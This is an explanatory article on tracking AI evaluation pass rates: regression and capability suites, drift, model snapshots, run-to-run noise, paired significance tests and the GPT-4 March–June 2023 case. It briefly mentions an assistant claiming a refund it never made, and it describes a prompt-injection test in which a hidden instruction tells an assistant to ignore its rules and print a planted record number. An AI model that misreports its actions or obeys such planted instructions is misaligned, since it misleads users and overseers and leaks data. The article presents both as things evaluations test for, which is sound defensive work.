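# Monitoring AI evaluation suites for drift and regression

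## Evaluation suites, pass rates and the possible causes of a fall

An evaluation suite is a named group of test cases that probe one kind of behaviour in an AI system and share a scoring rule. Teams that build products on large language models (the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude) run the same suites repeatedly and compare each result with earlier ones. Their main figure is the pass rate, the share of a suite's cases that the system passes in one run. The pass rate can fall because the system has become worse, the scorer is stricter, the set of cases is different or the run was unlucky, and the pass rate alone is not enough to identify the cause.

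### From one test case to a report

Anthropic's January 2026 engineering post *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches a test case for an online shop's customer service assistant, in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. The input is the customer's request and a test database that holds the order. The case also needs conditions for success.

The input goes first to the harness, the code around the model. The harness adds the shop's standing instructions and a list of tools, then sends the whole text to the model. The model either replies to the customer or requests a tool, such as the one that verifies identity. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the conversation ends or reaches a limit. A second model often plays the customer.

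The judge is the program, model or person that decides whether the output passes. In Anthropic's sketch, a program checks the records for a resolved ticket and a completed refund, because an assistant can announce a refund that it never made. The program also checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity, paid out no more than $100, sent a confirmation and took at most ten turns. Another model grades the conversation for empathy, clear explanation and agreement with the refund policy. The team must decide beforehand whether the output has to pass every check or reach a threshold on a weighted total.

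A case can fail even when the model did nothing wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published computations. A researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs and a move to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the 53-point gain came from the repairs and how much from the new harness.

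Suppose a report covers five suites of 200 cases each, and the refund suite drops from 190 passes to 170 while the others don't change. The refund suite's pass rate falls ten points, from 95% to 85%, but the combined pass rate falls only two. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, argue for separate thresholds for this reason. For a hypothetical coding assistant, they require a pass rate above 95% on database code, perfect compliance on output format and no security violations. They also tried 25 prompts on a range of Claude models and found that authentication and database functions stayed stable while tasks with structured output changed more. The trial was small and largely manual, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is.

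A change in even a single suite's pass rate is a net figure, so it can hide flips, which are cases whose results differ between two runs. If 14 of 200 cases flip from pass to fail and ten flip the other way, the pass rate falls by only two percentage points, though 24 cases have changed.

### Regression sets and capability suites

A system regresses when it does worse on cases that an earlier version handled correctly. To catch regressions, teams rerun a set of these cases, called a regression suite, after every change. Anthropic recommends a pass rate of nearly 100% for such a suite. A capability suite starts with a low pass rate, because it tests what the system cannot yet do and gives the team something to work towards. Once the system passes nearly all of a capability suite, Anthropic suggests that the suite "graduate" to a regression suite.

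A two-point fall in the pass rate is stronger evidence of a real change in a regression set than in a hard capability suite. In a suite of 200 cases, two points are four cases. If each case passes independently with probability *p*, the number of passes has a standard deviation of √(200·*p*·(1−*p*)), which is about 1.4 cases for a regression set with *p* = 0.99 and about 7 for a capability suite with *p* = 0.5. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 2 cases and 10 cases. A fall of four cases is therefore about two standard deviations in the regression set, enough to justify a closer look, but less than half of one in the capability suite. The regression set also has so few failures that the team can read them all.

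Scores on a hard suite can vary by several points between runs of the same system. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. Nothing changed between runs, but an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on about 37%. A two-point fall in a single run on such a suite is therefore weak evidence that the system has become worse. It may have, but the team would need more runs and a significance test to find out.

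Chance also affects regression sets. Anthropic calculates that a system with a 75% chance of passing a case will pass it three times in a row about 42% of the time. A team that admits cases after a few clean runs will therefore admit some unstable ones, which will later fail even though nothing has changed. Anthropic advises treating a decline in a regression set as a sign that something is broken, but this seems right only if the team has first established that the cases are stable. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) advise against blocking a code change because of a single noisy run, and prefer to follow the aggregate pass rate over batches of runs.

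### Drift, snapshots and aliases

Drift is any change in measured behaviour over time, for better or worse and from any cause. It includes regressions, which are losses on something that used to work. A model can improve on average and still regress on particular cases. Usage varies, and Chishti and colleagues use "behavioral drift" only for unintended changes that can violate an application's expectations.

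Machine-learning researchers also use "drift" to mean changes in the world around a system. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the right answer to an input changes. A frozen suite cannot reveal data drift because its inputs stay the same. Concept drift makes its expected answers out of date. For example, if the shop raises its refund limit to $150, an assistant that correctly refunds $120 will fail the old case.

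Whether the model behind a product can change depends partly on the name the product uses to call it. A snapshot is a model version that the provider promises to keep unchanged, while an alias is a name that the provider may point at a newer version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model", so that behaviour stays consistent. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the alias `gpt-5.6`, which sends requests to the model `gpt-5.6-sol`, and the name `chat-latest`, which follows the newest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI calls `chat-latest` a snapshot even though it regularly updates the underlying model, so the provider's label is not a reliable guide to whether a model will change.

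A model name without a date can be either an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic stopped including dates in model names with its 4.6 generation.

Anthropic undertakes to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the configuration constant under each snapshot name, but it reserves the right to change the serving stack (the hardware and software that run the model). The stack includes the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic that picks each next word. Anthropic acknowledges that updates to these occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

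### Adversarial and decision-quality suites

An adversarial suite consists of cases written or selected to make the system fail. Zhou describes a typical case, the prompt injection test. The tester hides an instruction in a document that the assistant will read, such as a line telling it to ignore its rules and print a customer's record number, a fictitious one that the tester has planted. The assistant passes if it carries on with the user's task and leaves the number out. A program can check for the number with a text search.

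A decision-quality suite scores whether the system chose correctly among answering, asking, declining, escalating and acting, given what it knew. The name is descriptive and has no standard definition. Mullen and Gunderman list one such case under "behavioral evaluations". The user gives a coding agent an underspecified request, and the agent passes if it asks a clarifying question instead of guessing.

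An agent that always asked questions would pass every case in a suite made up only of such requests. Anthropic met the same problem when it tested web search in its Claude.ai assistant, so the team wrote both questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

### Seven places where the cause can lie

The path of a test case suggests where to look when a pass rate falls.

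1. Model weights. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI updated the model behind `chat-latest`, so a team that called this name before and after that date tested two different models.
2. Serving stack. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI repaired an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, kept both model names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.
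3. Product harness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports differences of up to 11% in GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified from a switch of harness alone.
4. Test environment. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model with the same harness and tasks scored six points lower under the tightest computing limits than without limits.
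5. Judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes how a silent update to a grading model can set off an alarm about a system that has not changed.
6. Mix of cases. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line, dropped two tasks in version 4.0 because every current model solved them every time, and the loss of such easy passes lowers an average.
7. Chance. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between two equivalent runs.

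The *WatchPoint* runs used temperature 0, which should remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Bjarnason and colleagues found at least as much variation at temperature 0 as at ordinary settings. They attribute this to computational details such as rounding and how a server groups requests. Small differences early in a long task then lead the agent to a different solution.

A test's environment can change how hard the test is, as well as cause crashes. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources cut the infrastructure error rate from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score stayed within noise. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost four points, partly because the higher limits made the test easier by letting agents install and use large software libraries.

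Changing the judge is also awkward because nobody can predict whether the new one will be harsher or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that grade essays and found that severity shifted in all five comparisons, in no consistent direction even within one provider. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 judgements, found that a formula for converting between old and new scores fails when the new judge also ranks the outputs in a different order. In that case, a team has to regrade the old outputs with the new judge before it can compare pass rates.

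The team usually controls four of the seven causes (harness, environment, judge and mix of cases), and a good log will record what changed. For the weights and the serving stack, the team depends on the provider. Chishti and colleagues report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and they suspect an unannounced infrastructure change. They may be right, but chance explains the episode about as well, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and saw other outputs pass and fail on identical prompts. Separating the causes requires controlled reruns that change one element at a time.

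### When to rerun a frozen regression set

Zhou proposes a compact regression set for software in regulated fields such as clinical research. It holds cases from the core workflows along with failures that the team has seen before, and the team freezes it. It should then run automatically after any of these events:

- a change of model provider or model version;
- a change to the prompt templates or to the retrieval method, which finds documents and ranks them for inclusion in the prompt;
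- a major update to the document corpus from which the system retrieves.

Updates to an assistant's source documents are easy to forget because no code changes. A new edition of a product manual, for example, can lead the assistant to mix old and current procedures. After each run, the team compares the results with the earlier baseline under the same rules. Differences in wording are acceptable, but new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks count as regressions.

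Zhou's list is based on earlier literature and experience with one clinical research product, but engineers elsewhere have arrived at much the same practice. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a system that filters false alarms about leaked passwords and keys. The team reran its evaluation after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model, how inputs were built or the surrounding logic. It recorded the version of each with every result and changed one major element at a time.

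Triggers of this kind work only if the team knows that something has changed. A provider may update its serving stack without notice, so Zhou adds periodic reruns of selected tests on the live system, without specifying an interval. For changes to the test itself, Terminal-Bench uses version numbers to show what must be redone. A new first number means that tasks or resources have changed and everyone must rerun the agents. A new second number means that only the grading has changed, so the stored outputs just need to be graded again. If only the third number is new, old results remain valid.

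## Amazon's tests on degraded models: telling a fall from noise

When a rerun scores two or three points lower, the team first has to ask whether the same system could have produced both scores. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) describe a way to decide in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*. They work at Amazon and wanted to check models that engineers had compressed, or moved to faster software, to make them cheaper to run. Some of these changes should in theory not affect a model's answers. They serve as a control because a sound test should rarely report a decline after them.

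### Why an unchanged model can score differently twice

Rounding is a main reason results vary even at temperature 0. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and at temperature 0 it picks the most probable one. The probabilities come from rounded sums, which depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers.

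When a computer rounds its results, the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 has the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, 1,230 plus 8 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A model performs a huge number of these rounded additions for every token, often in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

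The order of the sums depends partly on how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and its software adds numbers in whatever order is fastest for a batch of that size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this as the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature 0. The same batch always yields the same result, but a customer cannot see or control which other requests are in it. The company sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers. The 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

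Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025) ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 setups with different graphics processor (GPU) types, GPU counts and batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the setups of 9 percentage points in the 16-bit format BF16 and zero in a 32-bit format. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, its BF16 standard deviation was only about one point. The differences began where two tokens were almost tied. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one setup, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so it encounters many such near-ties.

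Thinking Machines also wrote software that keeps the order of the sums the same whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the software. A team that runs its own model can accept this slowdown. It would still need a statistical test, because any real change to the model or the prompt also changes how near-ties are resolved, and this can produce right answers as easily as wrong ones.

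### Comparing the versions case by case

Take a suite of 1,000 cases on which the old version of a system passes 515 and the new version 485. The fall is three points. A table of both results for each case holds more information than the two totals:

| | Old version passes | Old version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **New version passes** | *d* = 450 | *c* = 35 |
| **New version fails** | *b* = 65 | *a* = 450 |

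The usual comparison of two percentages doesn't use this table and assumes that each run used a separate sample of 1,000 cases. The standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance difference) is then √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 2.2 points. A fall of three points is 1.34 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 9% of the time, so most teams would not flag it.

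But both versions answered the same cases, and on 900 of them they had the same result. Cases that were too hard for the old version were usually too hard for the new one, so much of the uncertainty in the two totals is shared and cancels in the difference. The old pass rate is (*b* + *d*)/*N* and the new one is (*c* + *d*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of cases. Subtracting the new rate from the old leaves (*b* − *c*)/*N*, so only the cases that flipped contribute to the difference.

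Kübler and colleagues describe the flips with two probabilities. The flip probability is the chance that the versions disagree on a case, estimated in the example as (*b* + *c*)/*N*, or 10%. The degradation probability is the chance that a flip goes from pass to fail, estimated as *b*/(*b* + *c*), or 65%. The new version is less accurate than the old one exactly when the degradation probability exceeds one half.

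This turns the problem into one about coins. If the versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, and *b* is the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin. The *p*-value is the probability of at least *b* heads:

*p* = Σ C(*b* + *c*, *k*) / 2^(*b* + *c*), summed over *k* from *b* to *b* + *c*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. At least 65 heads in 100 tosses has a probability of about 0.002. The same three-point fall that looked like a one-in-eleven accident is, after pairing, closer to one in 570. The standard error has shrunk from 2.2 points to 1.0.

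The statistician Quinn McNemar proposed the original version of this test in 1947. It compares (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), which is 9 in the example, with a chi-square distribution. His version is approximate and detects changes in both directions. Kübler and colleagues use the exact binomial probability and test only for falls, which makes the test more sensitive to degradation but unable to detect improvement. A team that wants to detect drift in either direction can double the one-sided *p*-value, which gives 0.0035 here.

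This test can mislead on a regression set, because the team picked its cases for having passed. If the run used to pick them also serves as the "old" result, *c* must be zero. Five unstable cases that happen to fail next time then give *p* = 1/32, or 0.03, even though nothing has changed. The team can avoid this by running the old version again after choosing the cases and comparing the new version with that fresh run, as long as the old version is still available. The test also can't reach the usual 5% level with fewer than five flips, since even four failures and no gains give *p* = 0.06. In that case, reading the failures is more useful.

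### What the test found in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on open-weight Llama and Mistral models. They mostly used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and six public benchmarks with 25,282 cases. They first made four changes that should not degrade the model: repeating the identical command, switching to different serving software, using one GPU instead of eight, and moving to an older type of GPU. Then they tested compressed versions, which store or compute the model's numbers with fewer bits. The table gives the results for five of the comparisons with the original run.

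| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Fall in points | One-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain rerun) | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Older GPU type | 327 | 363 | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit version (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.000017 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

The four supposedly lossless changes flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of all cases, and the test flagged none of the four changes. Four are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, since a test with a 5% rate would usually get all four right. Simulations, run 1,000 times for each setting, give better evidence. The false-alarm rate in them stayed at or below 5%, apart from sampling error.

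Noise also varied widely across the benchmarks. In the plain rerun, 328 of the 331 flips came from MATH, a set of 5,000 hard mathematics problems, where 6.6% of cases changed. Four other benchmarks had no flips. MATH probably had more because it requires long written solutions, in which a rounding difference can grow. A team should measure noise separately for each suite, because a two-point change may be routine in one suite but unusual in another.

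The model with a compressed cache (the stored intermediate results that a model reuses as it writes) lost only 0.79 points of accuracy overall. Its accuracy rose slightly on one benchmark and stayed level on two others. Yet 1,241 of its 2,283 flips went from right to wrong, and a fair coin tossed 2,283 times would give at least that many heads only about once in 60,000 trials. One rule of thumb from earlier work tolerates falls of up to two points, so it would miss this damage. Another, which flags a model when more than 5% of cases flip, would catch it but would also flag the FP8 version, which lost no accuracy even though it flipped almost as many cases (8.7%, compared with 9.0% for the compressed cache).

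On Llama 3.3 70B, the same compression of cache and attention lowered accuracy by 0.29 points, with *p* = 0.025. The claim that the method can detect falls of about 0.3% rests on this result. Detecting the fall took 20,282 cases and a model that flipped on only 4% of them. Even then, a real fall of 0.3 points would reach significance in only about two out of three such experiments, according to Kübler and colleagues' formula for the test's power.

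With 4-bit weights, the 70B model's score fell from 57% to 18%, a drop far too large to need a test. Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the same compressed model in other serving software, found a much smaller drop, and concluded that the first serving program probably had a bug. The test had correctly detected worse performance, but the weights were not the main cause.

### Three ways to combine benchmarks

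The *p*-values in the table come from a pooled test, which treats the flips from all six benchmarks as one set. Pooling gives every case the same weight, and the result does not depend on how the team divided the cases into suites. But like any combined pass rate, a pooled test can hide a fall in one small suite.

The second method, the max drop test, uses the suite whose fall is largest relative to its own noise. Picking the worst of several suites would exaggerate the evidence, so the test simulates fair coin flips for all the suites many times and counts how often the worst simulated fall is at least as extreme as the real one. The third, Fisher's method, computes a *p*-value for each suite and combines them into −2 Σ ln *pᵢ*. If the *T* suites are independent and none has really changed, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with 2*T* degrees of freedom.

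In simulations with up to 20 suites, the pooled test detected the degradation most often when every suite had degraded slightly, while the max drop test did best when only one had degraded. Fisher's method came between the two in both situations.

The choice of test can change the result, as it did for a version of the 8B model with 8-bit weights. That version had 577 flips from pass to fail and 549 the other way, so the pooled test did not detect a fall (*p* = 0.21). But on GPQA, a set of 1,192 graduate-level science questions, 17 of the 21 flips were from pass to fail. The max drop test and Fisher's method both gave a *p*-value of about 0.01. However, Fisher's method can show that something fell without showing where.

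### How small a fall a suite can detect

A fall that fails the test may still be real, because the suite may be too small to show it. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, works out what a suite of a given size can resolve. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For the test to catch a real difference four times in five, the difference must be larger still, by another 0.84 standard errors. The smallest fall that a suite reliably detects is therefore about

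2.8 × √(flip probability / *N*).

The following values, in percentage points, come from that formula:

| Cases in suite | 5% of cases flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 25,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many cases. A one-sided test can detect falls about 11% smaller than these figures. For the smallest suites, the formula is only a rough guide because it assumes a fair number of flips. Still, a team with 200 cases and an ordinary amount of noise cannot expect to notice a three-point loss from one pair of runs.

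Kotawala applied the calculation to 40 comparisons between five open models on four benchmarks. None of the seven gaps of two points or less met the standard, while all 23 gaps above five points did. In one of the close comparisons, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. McNemar's approximate test gave *p* = 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054, so whether the gap was significant at the 0.05 level depended on the test. The benchmark would have needed about 20,000 questions to detect a gap of that size reliably. A team should choose its test before it sees the result, and should not read much into whether a *p*-value falls just above or just below 0.05.

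Kotawala also found that several common sample-size calculators can lead users to plan a suite with half the cases it needs. The calculators assume two independent groups, and the error occurs when a user corrects their output for pairing in the obvious way. For one pair of models with accuracies of 65% and 60%, three of the five tools and formulas led to 515 cases instead of 1,028.

The formulas also assume that the cases are independent. Cases on the same topic, or paraphrases of one question, tend to have scores that rise and fall together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

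### What repeated runs add

Running each case several times often takes less work than writing new ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently from run to run, from data noise, which arises because the suite contains one set of questions out of many that would have served equally well. Averaging over runs reduces only prediction noise, so it helps less when more of the noise comes from the choice of questions.

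Wang estimates that two models' scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by at least 11 points to be significant if the analyst ignores pairing and runs each problem once. Pairing the results by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. In most of the comparisons Wang measured, prediction noise was the larger part of the noise that remained after pairing, so repeating the runs helped.

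*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports a more pessimistic result for a code benchmark. Between 59% and 95% of the variance in a model's scores came from lasting differences between problems, which rerunning cannot average away. By the usual formula, unlimited reruns would shrink the standard error of a single model's score by 23% at best and by less than 3% at worst. The two findings are compatible because differences in difficulty affect a single model's score in full but largely cancel when two similar models are compared on the same problems.

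Data noise is irrelevant, as Wang notes, when a team uses a regression set only to check whether the system still passes those particular cases. Repeated runs can then show whether it does. If the cases stand for a wider kind of behaviour, such as handling refunds correctly, the team also needs enough different cases.

Repeated runs do not count as new cases in McNemar's test. If ten cases flip, six to fail and four to pass, *p* is 0.38. Entering ten identical reruns as separate cases raises the counts to 60 and 40 and lowers *p* to 0.03, although the reruns add no information. Kübler and colleagues instead average the runs of each case and apply a permutation test, which randomly swaps the old and new averages within each case thousands of times and counts how often this produces a fall as large as the real one. They tried this on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with 24 runs per question.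 The test raised no alarm when a rerun of the unchanged model differed by half a point, but it did when a version with a quarter of the normal context length fell by seven points.

### Testing many suites at once

Each test at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. A team that tests five independent suites therefore has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). If it looks at all five and then tests only the worst, it has still in effect run five tests.

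The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate, here 0.05, by the number of tests, so with five suites a fall counts only if *p* is at most 0.01. Holm's method gives the same protection against any false alarm and misses fewer real falls. It sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. If the five values are 0.002, 0.011, 0.03, 0.40 and 0.70, only the first counts as a fall under Bonferroni, but the second also counts under Holm because 0.011 is below 0.0125. Holm's method then stops at 0.03, which is above 0.0167.

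A stricter significance threshold requires more cases for the same power. Bonferroni correction raises the number by about half for five tests and slightly more than doubles it for Kotawala's 40 comparisons, where it also increases the number of unresolved comparisons from 11 to 14. Kotawala fixes the set of comparisons before looking at any results, so an analyst can't drop some afterwards to keep a favoured finding significant.

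Monitoring over time multiplies tests in the same way. A team that tests its suite every week at the 5% level will get two or three false alarms a year from an unchanged system. Some methods remain valid however often the analyst checks the results, but on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that one such method needed 2.15 times as many cases as a single planned test. Rerunning the suite after an alarm is a simpler safeguard, since a fall caused by chance is unlikely to recur.

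Kübler and colleagues are more lenient in their own experiments. They flag a model if any of their three combined tests gives a *p*-value below 5%, which in theory allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15%, although their simulations suggest that it is lower. The 8B model's 0.79-point fall remains significant after any reasonable correction for running three tests. The 70B model's 0.29-point fall does not, because multiplying its smallest *p*-value of 0.025 by three gives 0.075. That fall may well be real, but the evidence is too weak for the word "confidently", which the paper's abstract applies to falls of 0.3%.

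### Removing cases that never flip

The test uses only flips, so cases on which both versions agree cost money without affecting the result. In the example of 1,000 cases, the 100 that flipped would have given the same *p*-value on their own. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend that sets used to detect degradation exclude cases that are unlikely to flip.

To identify in advance which questions could be left out, the Amazon researchers ran the original 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 exam questions, at a temperature of 0.3 to add some randomness. They removed the 5,604 questions whose result never changed. (They report 6,807 remaining questions, but the subtraction gives 6,428.) The smaller set kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by 4-bit weights and 1,662 of the 1,864 caused by the compressed cache. The method is worthwhile only for a team that tests many versions,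 because it takes about 21 to 23 tests to skip as many questions as the ten preliminary runs used.

Results on other small subsets are fairly encouraging. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that small subsets of large benchmarks predicted how models compare on new questions of the same kind almost as well as on the questions the subsets were drawn from. Subsets chosen separately for each subtask did slightly worse. But these results concern ranking models by general ability, whereas a regression set is meant to detect a fall in performance.

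Taken literally, the advice to remove stable cases would remove nearly every case from a good regression set. Randomness in word choice and mild compression, which shifts every calculation a little, mostly affect borderline cases. Other changes can break stable ones. If someone deletes the refund limit from the instructions for an online shop's assistant, the assistant may fail cases it had passed hundreds of times, and a rule based on past flips would remove those cases first.

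The compression experiments provide slight evidence of this. The removed questions had shown no change in ten noisy runs, yet they accounted for 14% of the flips under 4-bit weights and 11% under the compressed cache. Kübler and colleagues do not report how many of these flips went from pass to fail. Such failures would deserve particular attention, because a failure is less likely to be noise on a question the model had passed in all ten runs than on one where its results already varied.

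A pruned set therefore suits a team that compares many compressed versions of one model and wants a quick check of overall accuracy. A team testing changes to prompts, tools, retrieval or the model itself should keep the stable cases. If the full set is too expensive to run after every small edit, the team can run part of it each time and all of it before a release.

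## GPT-4 in March and June 2023: what a changed score showed

A pass rate can fall by far more than chance would explain without the model having lost an ability. The best-known example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By summer, many users believed that it had got worse, and some suspected OpenAI of lowering quality to save computing costs, which the company denied. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported figures that seemed to confirm that GPT-4 had got worse.

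The three researchers, from Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered all four versions as dated snapshots, so the study compared known versions and did not have to detect an unannounced change. The paper's first edition covered four tasks: identifying prime numbers, responding to sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. GPT-4 did much worse on two of them. It labelled 97.6% of 500 primes correctly in March but 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy". On 50 programming exercises, the share of answers that worked exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

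### A test set with only one right answer

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) soon objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the prime test were prime. A model that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers, which the original test had left out. Each number was the product of two primes, and none had a factor below 30, so a model could not take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that the number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

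A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose neither version can tell primes from composites. The old one answers "prime" 95% of the time, whatever the number, and the new one does so 5% of the time. Their expected results are:

| Test set | Old version passes | New version passes | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 primes | 190 (95%) | 10 (5%) | −90 |
| 200 composites | 10 (5%) | 190 (95%) | +90 |
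| 100 primes and 100 composites | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 0 |

If a share *s* of the cases are primes and a version answers "prime" with probability *q* whatever the number, its expected pass rate is *sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*). When *q* changes, the expected pass rate changes by (2*s* − 1) times as much. If half the cases are primes, this factor is zero and the expected pass rate stays the same. If 80% are primes, the same 90-point drop in *q* would still lower it by 54 points.

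The balanced set prevents the false collapse, but its total score hides the shift. In this example, about 90% of the cases change between correct and incorrect, with roughly equal numbers changing each way, so McNemar's test would not detect the shift. A team should therefore balance the set and also report each half separately. The same false collapse will appear when a refund assistant becomes more cautious if every request in its suite deserves approval.

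### What the revised study found

In August 2023 Chen and colleagues released an expanded edition that added four tasks and included composite numbers in the prime test. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If the set was half primes and the answers on the primes were unchanged from the first edition, the March version must have classified about 70% of the composites correctly, and the June version nearly all.

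This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who found that the March version did very poorly on composites. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. About two-thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5, and only about one in twenty has no factor below 30. A rule that calls a number composite only if it ends in one of those digits would score about 84% on an equal mix of primes and randomly chosen composites, but would call all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime. GPT-4 may not have used such a rule, but a score of 84% is not evidence that it used a better method.

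Chen and colleagues defended the March version's reasoning. They read eight of its worked solutions, chosen at random, and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. Narayanan and Kapoor were less impressed by the solution for 19,997, in which GPT-4 listed the primes up to 139 and then, without doing any division, wrote that none was a factor. They conceded that the line between carrying out the procedure and imitating it is unclear.

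The new edition also separated formatting from correctness in the programming test. The prompt had asked for code only, but the June versions usually added marks that make code display neatly on a web page. LeetCode, the site that supplied the exercises and judged the answers, could not run a program with these marks around it. Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the programs again:

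| Version | Accepted as written | Accepted after removing extra text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

*GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an outside recount that found the same result for GPT-4. In March, 26 programs were accepted; in June, five were accepted as written and 35 after the repair. The apparent loss of coding ability was therefore a formatting change. It is less certain that GPT-4 had become better at coding. The gain from 26 to 35 programs is 18 points, and if a fifth of the cases flip between passing and failing, a suite of 50 can reliably detect only changes of about 18 points or more.

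The drop in accuracy on one of the added tasks, counting happy numbers, is harder to dismiss. A whole number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Each of the 500 prompts instructed the model to think step by step and count the happy numbers in a short interval. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, and its average answer shrank from 2,163 characters to ten. The June version no longer wrote out its working and usually answered "one", which was right for about a third of the intervals.

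Chen and colleagues also asked these questions without the instruction to think step by step. The March version scored 27% and the June version 32%. The instruction added 57 points in March but only three in June, so most of the fall came from the June version's failure to follow it. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same missing steps when they repeated the prime test.

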